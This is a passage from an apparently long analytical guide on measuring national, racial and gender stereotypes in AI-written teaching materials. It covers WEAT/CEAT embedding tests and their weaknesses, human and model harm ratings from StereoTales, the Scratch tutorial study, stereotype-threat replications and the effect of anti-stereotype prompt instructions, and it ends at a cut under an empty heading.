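The averages are 0.10 and 0.00, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.062, so the effect size is about 1.6. (A program that divides by the number of words, rather than that number minus one, when calculating the standard deviation will get 1.9.) By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so 1.6 would count as very large.

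But the similarities themselves barely differ. If every association score were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.6, because the standard deviation would shrink too. The effect size also depends on the spread of scores within each group. If the Chinese words scored 0.18 and 0.02 and the Nigerian words 0.01 and −0.01, the averages would be the same as before and both Chinese words would still score above both Nigerian ones, but the effect size would fall to 1.1. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves more generally that the effect size can change while the groups remain just as separable. A report should therefore give the raw scores as well as the effect size.

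The benchmarks for effect size come from research on people, where the standard deviation describes how much individuals vary. The "subjects" in WEAT are words, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress, so an effect size of 0.8 does not mean that a text is as prejudiced as people who score 0.8 on the psychological test.

The last step is a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the target words between the two groups and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original. With two words per group, there are only six possible arrangements, so even the most extreme result has a p-value of 1 in 6, or 17%. Three words per group allow 20 arrangements, which lowers the minimum to 5%, and eight allow 12,870, which lowers it to less than 0.01%.

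Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured word associations in GloVe embeddings, using an effect size with a maximum of 2. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were (1.50), and European American names more than African American names (1.41). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81). A related measure of how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs, so embeddings record real social patterns as well as prejudices.

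### Adding context with CEAT

GloVe has one embedding for "warm", whether the word describes a teacher or a loaf of bread. Newer language models calculate a separate embedding each time a word occurs, based on the words around it, so the same test can give many different results depending on which sentences are used. With five words in each of the four sets and two sentences to choose from for each word, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of sentences.

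Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, proposed CEAT, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test, to summarise these results. It works as follows:

1. Collect sentences that contain each target and attribute word. Guo and Caliskan used Reddit comments from 2014.
2. Pick one sentence at random for each word and take the word's embedding from it.
3. Calculate the WEAT effect size for that combination.
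4. Repeat 10,000 times.
5. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average.

The weights come from a random-effects model, a method for combining medical or psychological studies whose true results may differ. Each effect size ESᵢ has a within-sample variance Vᵢ, which CEAT defines as the square of the standard deviation in the effect-size formula. A second quantity, the between-sample variance, measures how much the effect sizes differ from one combination of sentences to another:

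between-sample variance = (Q − (N − 1)) ÷ c, or 0 if that is negative

Here N is the number of samples, Wᵢ = 1 ÷ Vᵢ, Q = ΣWᵢESᵢ² − (ΣWᵢESᵢ)² ÷ ΣWᵢ, and c = ΣWᵢ − ΣWᵢ² ÷ ΣWᵢ. The weights and the combined effect size (CES) are then:

vᵢ = 1 ÷ (Vᵢ + between-sample variance)

CES = Σ(vᵢ × ESᵢ) ÷ Σvᵢ

Three invented samples show how it works:

| Sample | Effect size | Within-sample variance | Weight |
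|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 6.24 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.006 | 6.16 |

The between-sample variance, which measures how much effect sizes vary between contexts, is 0.156. This is far larger than any of the within-sample variances, so the weights are nearly equal and the combined effect size of 0.597 is almost the same as the plain average of 0.6.

CEAT's significance test is much less useful than its score. The test's standard error, √(1 ÷ Σvᵢ), shrinks as the analyst draws more samples, even though more draws from the same sentences add no new evidence about the language. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.4, then 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.004. A combined effect of 0.02, a tenth of the "small" benchmark, is then five standard errors from zero and highly significant. Guo and Caliskan report five tests that were significant with 10,000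 samples but not with 1,000, although the effect sizes changed by less than 0.1.

Guo and Caliskan applied CEAT to four language models from 2018 and 2019. All the results in this table have p-values below 10⁻³⁰:

| Association | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| musical instruments with pleasant words, weapons with unpleasant ones | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
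| men's names with careers, women's with family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

GPT-2's low scores for race give little support to their conclusion that it is the least biased of the four models, because the test fails on GPT-2 even in the control cases. The first two rows are these controls, which should give large positive scores because nearly everyone finds flowers and violins more pleasant than cockroaches and guns. In GPT-2, the first control score is barely above zero and the second is negative. GPT-2 also wrote the insulting texts about nationalities in the experiment by Venkit and colleagues.

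### Four scores for four lessons

People normally choose the words for CEAT by hand, and Peng and colleagues wanted to automate this step. They developed their method on 10 AI-written scripts for training online tutors, many of which contained gender, racial or national bias, and tested it on four other educational texts.

The program splits a text into passages and creates OpenAI embeddings to find the relevant ones. GPT-4o then lists the groups and their attributes. Its prompt contains examples and instructions to make the list exhaustive and leave out inferred terms. The three annotators worked independently from written rules and settled disagreements by discussion.

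For the lesson about six successful students, the target words on the two lists were identical. The similarity in meaning between the attribute lists ranged from 0.76 for the Indian-American student to 0.89 for the German one. Peng and colleagues treat anything above 0.7 as strong similarity, but they do not report how similar the lists for different students were. All the lists consist of compliments about studying and working, so the German and Chinese lists might also have been fairly similar to each other. This makes it hard to tell how impressive 0.76 is.

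They then calculated a CEAT score for each of the four texts from each set of lists:

| Text | Score from annotators' lists | Score from GPT-4o's lists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1273 | −0.1014 | 0.0259 |
| 2 | 0.0428 | 0.0191 | 0.0237 |
| 3 | 0.2300 | 0.2406 | 0.0106 |
| 4 | −0.1664 | −0.1721 | 0.0057 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.993, which Peng and colleagues present as evidence that the method assesses bias reliably.

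The two sets of scores are close, with no pair differing by more than 0.026. The high correlation alone would not show this, because scores can correlate perfectly even when one set is always double the other. For these four texts, GPT-4o could have replaced the annotators without changing the scores much.

Four texts are too few to show how well GPT-4o would do on others. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.70 to 1.00, so the agreement could be nearly perfect or only fairly good. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they need more texts and trials in real classrooms. They also don't report scores for the lists the annotators made separately before their discussion. Those scores would have shown whether GPT-4o differed from the annotators more than they differed from one another.

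Even a perfect correlation would not show that the score measures stereotyping. Both columns come from applying the same formula to nearly the same words, so almost any formula would produce similar columns, probably even one that averaged the number of letters in the attribute words. Validating the score would require comparing it with an independent judgement, such as readers' ratings of how strongly each lesson stereotypes its characters.

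### What the four scores could mean

Only text 3 reaches the benchmark for a small effect. Texts 1 and 4 have negative scores, and text 2 is close to zero. The test thus seems to have found very little bias in three of the four texts, possibly because there was little to find. But Peng and colleagues do not say which score, if any, belongs to the lesson about the six students, so readers cannot check whether the method would flag the one text whose national pattern they can see.

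A low score may also come from averaging, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. WEAT and CEAT compare two groups at a time, so six nationalities form 15 pairs. When a text contained several groups, Peng and colleagues averaged the scores for the pairs. Suppose three pairs score 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1. Two of these are large effects, but the average is 0.07. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.6, but that average will be above zero even when all the differences are due to chance.

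The meaning of a negative score depends on which attribute words the researchers used for each pair. The paper lists separate attributes for each nationality but does not specify which lists were used in each comparison. If the Chinese–German comparison used the Chinese and German lists, a positive score means each group's words are closer to its own list, and a negative score means they are closer to the other group's. On this reading, the words for groups in texts 1 and 4 are slightly closer to the other group's attributes. If every pair used the same two attribute lists, the sign depends on which group the program happened to put first.

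Taking the attribute words from the lesson being tested creates a further problem. Suppose a lesson describes Li Wei as a forgetful skateboarder and Michael Jensen as a shy violinist, and an extractor lists those traits as the attribute words. If the embeddings also come from the lesson's sentences, each student's name will tend to be close to his own traits because they occur together. The lesson could then get a high bias score just for describing two different people. This reasoning is circular because the same text is used both to choose the traits and to show that they belong to the group.

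Embeddings trained on other texts would avoid this circularity. A high score would mean that the lesson's traits match associations already common in those texts, which is closer to what "stereotype" means. But the scores would depend heavily on the embedding model, and the paper does not name the one it used.

The method also uses only three target words for each student. Guo and Caliskan normally use at least eight words for each concept in their tests of social groups, and warn that small sets represent a concept poorly. "Li Wei" and "China" indicate the same nationality but have little else in common, so replacing one word in a set of three could change the score considerably.

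### "Door" and "curtain"

Sensitivity to word choice is the oldest criticism of these tests. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that they could make WEAT give opposite answers about two ordinary objects:

| Attribute words | Gap between the association scores | Size of effect | WEAT result |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "door" is more male than "curtain" |
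| woman / man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "door" is more female than "curtain" |

With one target word in each group, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap, because the two scores alone determine the standard deviation. Larger sets do not force a maximum score, so this objection applies only to tiny word sets. Ethayarajh and colleagues' other objection applies more widely. They proved that, in GloVe and similar embeddings, a neutral word can score as biased on WEAT merely because one attribute word is more common than the other. "Man" and "woman" are about equally common, but "disciplined" and "resourceful" may not be. Their proposed replacement, RIPA, uses matched pairs such as "man" and "woman". It is hard to apply to nationalities because "Chinese" has no natural opposite.

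The word lists can also contain prejudices. One list of negative human traits, for example, includes "boyish". *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an earlier argument that researchers should check why each word is on a list before using it.

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, repeated several embedding tests and found that seemingly minor decisions could change the results. In a test for stereotypes of African American women, Guo and Caliskan had shortened "fried-chicken" to "chicken". When Husse and Spitz kept the full phrase, two GPT-2 scores rose from −0.19 to 0.48 and from −0.14 to 0.30, a reversal they attribute to this choice. An older test, which used whole sentences, had a coding error. Correcting it changed ELMo's score for linking men with careers from −0.38 to 1.38.

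CEAT did better than the older tests, and Husse and Spitz describe their results as only marginally different from the originals. That is fair for ELMo but understates the differences for the other models. In BERT, the score for one test of stereotypes about African American women fell from 1.00 to 0.51, which by the usual benchmarks is a drop from a large effect to a medium one. The score for a test about illness fell from 0.40, a small effect, to 0.02, effectively none.

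A low WEAT score is weaker evidence of no bias than a high score is of bias. WEAT measures only the difference between two groups, so if "Chinese" and "Nigerian" are both much closer to "obedient" than to "inventive", the effect size can be zero. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that WEAT can miss associations in this way. *The SAME score* (2022) concludes that WEAT can help show that a particular bias is present, but can't measure how much bias there is or certify that there is none. The paper also calls high effect sizes a certain sign of bias, but the "door" and "curtain" example shows that they are not.

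### Do the scores predict what a model does?

Many researchers have used WEAT to predict whether a language system will behave unfairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether this works in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings in English and Spanish, made them more or less biased, and measured the effect on two kinds of program, one that works out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detects hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, lower WEAT scores did not reliably go with fairer behaviour. The two were moderately correlated in a few conditions, but in most they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

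Katô and Miyao (2024) give a good reply to part of this in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They point out that the earlier study often compared different biases, such as "boys are good at math" in the embeddings and "doctors are men" in the program's behaviour. When they repeated the comparison with word sets taken from the behavioural tests, some correlations became moderate to high, while others stayed close to zero.

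The evidence for newer kinds of embedding is also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found a strong correlation between one variant of WEAT and bias in a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. However, it compared only five models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared CEAT with measures of how toxic or negative models' outputs were. In most areas, CEAT had fewer significant positive correlations with these measures than a rival metric based on word probabilities. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that a model's associations with social status do not reliably predict biased decisions. An association may not affect a model's decisions,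 especially if the task supplies better evidence.

This criticism matters less for someone who applies CEAT to finished lessons. The lessons are already the model's behaviour, so the score only has to describe the text, not predict what the model will do. But the criticism does mean that running CEAT on a model's embeddings can't establish that its lessons are safe, just as the RUTEd results are a reason not to rely on a quiz score.

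### When the embedding model supplies the stereotype

An embedding model learns associations before it processes a lesson. If it learned from web text to associate "Chinese" with "disciplined", the lesson's CEAT score will reflect that text as well as the lesson. A sentence in the lesson saying that Li Wei was *not* disciplined may do little to move the embeddings of the two words apart.

Names are a particular problem because they can affect similarity scores more than plot does. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared short stories using several embedding models. Two models from OpenAI gave stories with the same names but different plots a higher similarity (0.83 and 0.81) than stories with the same plot but different names (0.76 and 0.74). The study addresses this by removing names before creating the embeddings. That works for comparing plots, but CEAT requires words that identify the group,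 and one of the three target words in Peng and colleagues' method is a name.

The publisher with 200 passages for each nationality could estimate how much of a score comes from the embedding model by swapping all the nationality words, places and names between two sets of passages and repeating the test. Suppose the original passages about Chinese and Nigerian pupils give an effect size of 0.9 for linking Chinese words with discipline. After the swap, the score would become −0.9 if it came entirely from what the passages describe, and would stay at 0.9 if it came entirely from the embedding model.

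A score of 0.5 after the exchange would mean that most of the association came from the embedding model. If the two influences add up, the model contributes (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7 and the passages contribute (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.2. Any remaining cues will make these estimates less accurate, but if the score hardly changes, there is good reason not to attribute the association to the passages.

### Uses that remain

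Embedding tests work best for large collections and for questions chosen in advance. *Argument from Old Man's View* (2020), which applied WEAT to online debates, notes that its approach is less suitable for small datasets, "let alone single texts". That study trained embeddings on the debates themselves, which takes far more text than using a ready-made model. But CEAT has a similar difficulty with a single lesson, because a name that occurs 12 times provides only 12 contexts, even if the test draws 10,000 samples from them.

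With 1,200 passages, the publisher could test one expected stereotype, such as whether Chinese pupils are associated more closely with discipline than with leadership. The attribute words should come from published research on stereotypes or from a separate set of passages, with at least eight words in each set. Recalculating the score with one word left out each time would show whether the result depends on a single word. A control test, such as one comparing flowers and insects, would show whether the embedding model can detect an obvious association.

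For six nationalities, it is better to score each group separately on the same two attribute sets than to average the results of 15 pairwise comparisons. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), which extends these tests to generated video, includes a version for a single group. In that study, human judgements of the associations matched the direction of the test results for the occupations and awards with significant biases.

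The publisher could run a similar check by asking readers to rate how strongly each of 60 groups of passages links a nationality with discipline. If the ratings and scores had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.41 to 0.74. That correlation is much lower than 0.993, but it would be better evidence that the score measures what readers notice.

Embeddings are also useful for searching the passages, without calculating a bias score. A program can rank all 1,200 passages by their similarity to "a disciplined pupil who follows a strict routine" and find some that never use the word "disciplined". Someone can then read the top 100, discard the false matches and add the missing words to the dictionary or the extractor's instructions. Because a person checks the matches, errors in the embeddings add some reading time but are not reported as findings about a nationality.

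## Judging whether a difference is a stereotype and whether it harms learners

By now the publisher may have a list of differences that are too large for chance to explain: Nigerian pupils live in villages, Chinese pupils are disciplined, and so on. Neither counts nor similarity scores can tell an editor which of these to change. That depends on what people believe, what is true and what the text is for. Four questions help:

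- Does the difference match a known stereotype?
- Does it reflect a real frequency?
- Does it narrow the range of things that members of the group do in the texts?
- Would the text be poorer without it?

### How to answer them

Almost any difference sounds like a familiar stereotype once someone sees it in a table. It is safer to ask people beforehand what others around them believe about Chinese or Nigerian students, then compare their answers with the results. Published lists of stereotypes also help, but they can be outdated or incomplete. One American list, for example, had no words for Black women's resilience.

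To check an attribute against its real frequency, the editor needs a statistic about the right population and has to compare how common the attribute is in the stories and in reality, not just whether it is common in both. Suppose 35% of a country's children live in villages, but a model's stories place 85% of them there. Village life is common in that country, but the stories more than double its rate. Lift can't show this because it is calculated from the stories alone.

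Narrowing appears in the range of roles a group is given. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) examined more closely the school stories that Shieh and colleagues had collected. Sarah mentors another student in about half of her stories, struggles in fewer than a quarter, and appears about equally often in science subjects and the humanities. Maria struggles in about 93% of hers. A story in which Sarah fails a test does little harm to how people see Sarahs because thousands of other stories show her doing well, while very few show Maria doing well.

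To answer the last question, the editor gives the trait to a different character and rereads the passage. If "methodical" suits Aisha as well as it suits Li Wei, the lesson requires the student to be methodical but not to be Chinese.

### Fjords, discipline, schooling and a festival

| Difference | Known stereotype? | Real frequency? | Narrows the group? | Poorer without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
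| fjords in Norwegian stories | a tourist's image of the country | Norway has many fjords | only if most stories have one | a geography lesson would be |
| disciplined Chinese students | yes, a positive one | no agreed measure | yes, if they rarely lead or joke | rarely |
| immigrants with little schooling | yes, a negative one | in some countries, for some groups | yes | a lesson on migration might be |
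| a festival in a story that a teacher requested about a festival | sometimes | the festival is real | not in one story | yes, it is the subject |

Fjords are the easiest case because they describe a place and imply very little about what Norwegians are like. An editor can leave them in any single story and make sure that a series of ten also includes a Norwegian who lives in a flat in Oslo.

"Disciplined" is harder to judge because the facts can't settle it. Someone could look up how many hours Chinese pupils spend on homework, but long hours may reflect an exam system or a parent's wishes as much as a pupil's character. The editor can see, however, that most Chinese pupils in the hypothetical count of 100 stories are disciplined and few lead the group. Removing discipline from the collection would be a mistake, because it is useful to show children. The editor can correct the narrow portrayal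 by making more pupils of other nationalities disciplined and letting some Chinese pupils take charge or forget their homework.

The festival story differs from the others because the teacher's request created the link. A count of festivals in stories about festivals measures what teachers ask for, so the publisher should leave those stories out of the comparison. This does not apply to the gpt-4o-mini stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected, because nobody asked for the festivals in them. Even in a requested story, the editor should check everything the teacher did not ask for, such as whether the only character with a job in the city is also the one who has forgotten the old songs.

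A text can also pass on a stereotype while contradicting it. In one ChatGPT 4 story that Vassel and colleagues quote, Ben, a Native American student, "defied stereotypes" by excelling in economics and winning a scholarship to Harvard. An extractor would list Ben as gifted and successful, but a child who reads the story also learns that people expect Native Americans to be bad at economics.

### What a British panel called harmful

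*StereoTales* recruited 247 adults in the United Kingdom, half of them women, to judge the associations found in the stories. Each participant saw 50 associations and said on a five-point scale whether they agreed that each one "reinforces a harmful stereotype". The instructions defined a harmful stereotype as a widely held belief about a group that could contribute to prejudice, discrimination or unfair treatment. About eight people rated each association, and *StereoTales* counts it as harmful if the median rating was 4 ("agree") or higher. Participants also said whether they thought each association was frequent in real-world data.

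| Association | Mean harm rating | Frequent in reality, according to most raters? |
|---|---|---|
| works in agriculture → illiterate | 4.62 | yes |
| from Oceania → basic education | 4.57 | no |
| lives in a city → childless | 4.29 | yes |
| from South-Eastern Asia → basic education | 4.14 | yes |
| low income → immigrant | 4.00 | yes |
| Jewish → business, finance or law | 3.86 | no |
| from sub-Saharan Africa → science or technology | 1.57 | don't know |
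| child → student | 1.12 | yes |

The order of these rows means little, because raters of the same association typically differed by about a point, which gives an average of eight ratings a margin of error of roughly 0.7. It doesn't show that childless city-dwellers suffer a worse stereotype than poor immigrants do. The cut-off is also unreliable, because if 60% of the British public would call an association harmful, a panel of seven would still miss it 29% of the time.

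Participants saw only bare statements, such as that one group has a basic education more often than others, and never read the stories, so their judgments could not account for how a story presented the idea. They might have judged it differently in a story about a refugee who missed years of school because of a war.

The ratings are least useful for flattering stereotypes. One worked example in the instructions associated Muslims with literacy and commented that this association "may be considered a positive one", which probably nudged participants towards treating flattering stereotypes as harmless. The panel also never rated the stereotype that Chinese students are disciplined.

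### True and harmful at once

For 26 of the 50 associations with the highest harm ratings, most raters believed that the association was frequent in the real world. Raters had been instructed that harm and frequency were independent questions, and they appear to have treated them that way.

However, their beliefs are not evidence of what is true. Most of them said that illiteracy is no more common among people with low incomes, although worldwide it is. An editor who wants to know whether a pattern is real should look for statistics rather than rely on opinions.

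People disagree about whether a teaching text should include a difference that the statistics support. Leaving it out can misinform pupils. If every immigrant in a unit on migration has a degree, pupils will not learn that wars, fees and borders interrupt people's schooling, and a child whose parents left school at 12 may find nobody familiar in it. A rule against accurate differences would also leave editors with characters who don't seem to come from any particular place.

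The argument against basing characters on real group differences is that stories can mislead children about those differences. A nine-year-old who reads about an immigrant character missing school can't tell whether this is true of 55% of immigrants or 95%. Stories also tend to leave out causes such as war or school fees, and without them, missing school can seem like part of what immigrants are like.

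Repetition makes this worse. If 55% of the immigrants in some country left school early, a writer who always picks the likeliest background will give it to 100% of the immigrant characters. Although each story is defensible, the collection gives a false picture of the group, much as the 134 Tajik bedtime stories set in mountains do.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of text. An accurate difference belongs in an explanatory passage, which can give the figure, the date and the reasons. In stories and exercises, the real rate works better as an upper limit. If 55% of immigrants have little schooling, no more than about 11 of 20 immigrant characters should. In a set of fraction problems, there is seldom a reason to mention schooling.

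### Models as judges

A model could do the rating instead of a paid panel. *StereoTales* gave the same questions to the 23 models that had written the stories, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the human averages. That is better than it sounds, because the human averages are noisy. The spread in the raters' answers suggests that even a perfect judge of average British opinion would have reached only about 0.8.

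A publisher would normally use one model, though, and single models did worse, with correlations ranging from 0.46 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for the best two. Google's models were lenient, while most of OpenAI's were harsher.

Compared with the panel, models underrated the harm of associations involving age, religion, education, income, employment and immigration status, and slightly overrated the harm of those involving gender. The gaps are small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. But many of the harmful associations that models produce also involve education, employment and income, so models judge harm least reliably where their output most needs checking. The stereotype of the poorly educated immigrant is one such association.

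Judging whole lessons seems to be harder still. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypes in Scratch Programming Tutorials*, Graßl, Fein and Fraser (2025) studied 73 tutorials for Scratch, a language in which children program by snapping blocks together. Six people with a background in computing education rated each tutorial on 18 criteria and said whether it was aimed at girls, at boys or at everyone. These raters identified 14 tutorials as gendered. GPT-4.1 identified two when given the code, description and images, and none when also given the 18 criteria.

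The human raters gave their highest stereotype score to "Dress Up Tera", a tutorial in which children choose clothes and accessories for a character. GPT-4.1's assessment described the tutorial as inclusive, citing the neutral clothes and Tera's lack of gendered features such as eyelashes. The assessment did not take into account the dressing-up activity itself.

GPT-4.1 was also extremely consistent. Over five repeats, its verdicts had a kappa of 0.97 without the criteria and 0.99 with them, compared with 0.58 for the six people. Choosing a judge by consistency would have meant choosing the wrong one. If a publisher does use a model, people should review everything it scores above a low cut-off, say 3 out of 5, and a sample of what it passes.

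### Who should rate

About 90% of the *StereoTales* panel was White, and everyone on it lived in Britain. The researchers chose a single-country panel because they argued that a worldwide one would give polarised ratings that are hard to summarise. They acknowledge that British raters may not recognise a stereotype that is obvious in Hindi or Arabic, and they treat their counts of harmful associations as minimums.

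Polarised ratings give a publisher useful information that a single median can hide. Suppose 25 British teachers and 5 Nigerian teachers rate the association between Nigerian pupils and villages. Most of the British teachers choose 2, and all the Nigerian teachers choose 5. The median of the 30 ratings is 2, so the association passes even though every Nigerian teacher objected to it. Reporting a separate median for each group would show this disagreement and takes no extra work.

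Belonging to a group doesn't make someone an expert on stereotypes, and members of a group may disagree. Experience in looking for stereotypes also matters. In the Scratch study, two of the six raters noticed more implicit stereotypes, while the other four mostly reacted to things like pink colour schemes. A sensible small panel would include members of the groups concerned, teachers who know the age group, and at least one person who has looked for stereotypes before.

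### Are human-written materials any better?

A publisher that rejects a stereotyped AI-written passage will use something else, often an older passage written by a person, which may also be stereotyped. The Scratch tutorials are a rare case where AI-written and existing material can be compared directly. The existing tutorials included "Dress Up Tera" and "Clone Wars", a space shooter that the raters thought was aimed at boys. The tutorials aimed at girls also taught less programming, and some could run without any loops or conditions.

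The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 16 descriptions of new tutorials, half of them with an instruction to be gender-inclusive. On a scale where 5 is the most stereotyped, educators gave these descriptions overall scores between 1.3 and 1.9, compared with an average of 2.17 for the existing tutorials. The instruction made no measurable difference to the overall scores. The remaining stereotypes were subtler. For example, in one inclusive version, a girl had a paintbrush and a boy had a can of spray paint.

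This comparison is somewhat biased in the model's favour. The raters saw the existing tutorials on their websites but judged the generated ones from written descriptions, which can leave out visual details such as a pink food truck in the background. Most of the raters also differed between the two sets. And the researchers seem to have counted an existing tutorial as gendered if at least one rater said so. By that standard, 3 of the 16 generated tutorials (19%) were gendered, the same share as for the existing ones. So GPT-4.1's stereotypes were milder but may not have been rarer.

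Published children's books are not a high standard either. In *What We Teach About Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2023) used image analysis and word counts to measure who appears in a century of widely read children's books. They found that characters with darker skin became more common over time, but the most influential books persistently showed more light-skinned characters than other books did, even among characters of the same race. Overall, the books also favoured male characters.

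Buyers and libraries are part of the reason. In an earlier version of the study, Adukia and colleagues report that people tend to buy books centred on their own identities, that books centred on non-dominant groups cost more, and that libraries serving mostly White communities hold fewer copies of them. Free AI-written stories could in principle fill that gap. But the evidence so far on who appears by default is not encouraging. When models gave an animal a gender, they made it male even more often than human writers did.

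These studies cover gender and skin colour, so they don't show whether people write about disciplined Chinese students as often as models do. A publisher could run its own older passages through the same extractor to see whether the model is adding a stereotype or continuing one.

### Stereotype threat

Most claims that stereotyped texts harm learners rest on research into stereotype threat, the worry that one's own failure will confirm a negative belief about one's group. Vassel and colleagues make this argument about AI-written classroom stories, citing an experiment in which flashing words such as "dress" and "lipstick" too quickly for women to notice made them prefer the arts to maths. But Vassel and colleagues did not measure how the stories affected students, and they deliberately chose the most egregious ones.

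The best-known claim is that stereotype threat lowers test scores, but large studies have found little support for it. In a 2005 study of 45 women, Johns, Schmader and Martens found that women scored 0.82 standard deviations lower on a maths test when they were told that it measured gender differences. Eight laboratories repeated the study with 822 women for *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026). They found an effect of 0.006 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that rules out anything much larger than 0.15. The magazine National Review describes a preregistered school experiment with 2,064 students, in which telling girls about gender differences on a maths test did not change the gap between girls and boys.

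There is less evidence on race. Alston, Darity and colleagues ran experiments at a historically Black university and found that stereotype threat had no effect on performance, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man. Students at such a university may be less exposed to the threat than Black students elsewhere. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, designed its *PSA005* project to settle the question with about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. The project was apparently still under way in early 2026.

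Researchers who know the field well disagree about what remains of stereotype threat. Inzlicht (2026), in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, recounts how an older essay, republished as "The Downfall of Stereotype Threat", drew a long public reply from Murphy, *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. Murphy argues that the threat is an experience and that lower scores are only one possible result, which occurs only when the stereotype is on people's minds, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. Murphy also reports a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's maths scores has faded as attitudes changed, while the effect for Black people persists.

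It is reasonable to distinguish feeling threatened from scoring badly, and a pupil's discomfort matters even if their marks don't change. But researchers can rescue any theory by adding conditions after a failed replication. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replications, calls for the theory to specify in advance when a stereotype should impair performance.

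The dispute may matter less for a reading passage. A child reading about a struggling Maria is not taking a hard, high-stakes test, so Murphy's conditions would not predict a lower score. *Expanding the Research on Stereotype Threat* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2011) describes a closer match, a Stanford experiment on learning in which students studied the meanings of 24 obscure words and the threat hindered Black students' learning. But that result is old, and the test-score findings from the same literature have since failed to replicate.

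### Do compliments help or hurt?

There is little reason to expect a story that uses a positive stereotype, such as the brilliant Chinese mathematician, to raise learners' scores. A 1999 study seemed to show that Asian American women did better on a maths test after a reminder that they were Asian, and worse after a reminder that they were women. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and found that the reminders made no difference.

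A flattering stereotype more plausibly harms learners through other people's expectations. A teacher who assumes that Chinese pupils are diligent may overlook one who is falling behind, and classmates who have read many stories about studious Chinese children may not think of one as a team captain. Studies of stereotype threat can't detect this harm because they test the people a stereotype describes, not those who come to believe it.

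### Effects of AI-written material on pupils

No published study appears to have measured how stereotypes in AI-written lessons affect pupils. Graßl and colleagues say their findings still need testing in classrooms, and Vassel and colleagues call for such research. A report on a set of lessons can therefore say that they contain a stereotype and that a panel considered it harmful, but not that pupils learned less or thought worse of anyone.

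An editor doesn't need proof of harm to learners to make an easy correction. A lesson about six students in which only the American leads is a poor portrayal of the group, whether or not it lowers anyone's marks. Proof matters more for decisions with larger consequences, such as banning a tool that saves teachers hours a week.

A useful trial would randomly give some pupils the stereotyped passages and others a balanced set over several weeks, then ask them all who they would pick as a team leader or study partner. The trial would have to be large. By the same rule of thumb as for texts, it would need about 16 ÷ d² pupils per group, where d is now the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.82 would take 24 pupils per group, and detecting one of 0.15 would take 711. Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils would raise the number, because classmates share a teacher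 and influence one another.

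## Revising the materials and testing the revision

A teacher who finds a stereotype in a lesson can edit that lesson before the next class. A publisher can also change the prompt used for a whole series, or the mix of characters across the series. The developer of a teaching tool can change the hidden instructions that the tool adds to every request, which affects more texts than any editor could read. The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt.

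### Telling a model to avoid stereotypes

The *StereoTales* researchers ran 3,555 story prompts through 23 models under three conditions. The first had no instruction about fairness. The second asked for "a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the third for a story that "does not propagate or rely on stereotypes". They then counted the distinct associations in each condition:

| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
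|---|---|---|
| none | 393 | 94 |
| fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| no stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

Only the explicit ban made a statistically significant difference, cutting the number of associations by 17%. Harmful associations fell by 14%, but that drop was not significant after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.12).

The paper's main text describes the second instruction as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the instruction itself mentions neither diversity nor inclusion. The result therefore provides no evidence about the effect of asking for a diverse cast.

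The ban removed 30 harmful associations and added 17 that were absent without an instruction, so its whole measured benefit was a net reduction of 13. The 17 additions seem to be ordinary variation rather than one set of stereotypes replacing another, because the fairness instruction, which had no overall effect, also added 17 and removed 17.

The ban might still do nothing about disciplined Chinese pupils, because *StereoTales* did not record personality traits.

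### Asking for "a different story"

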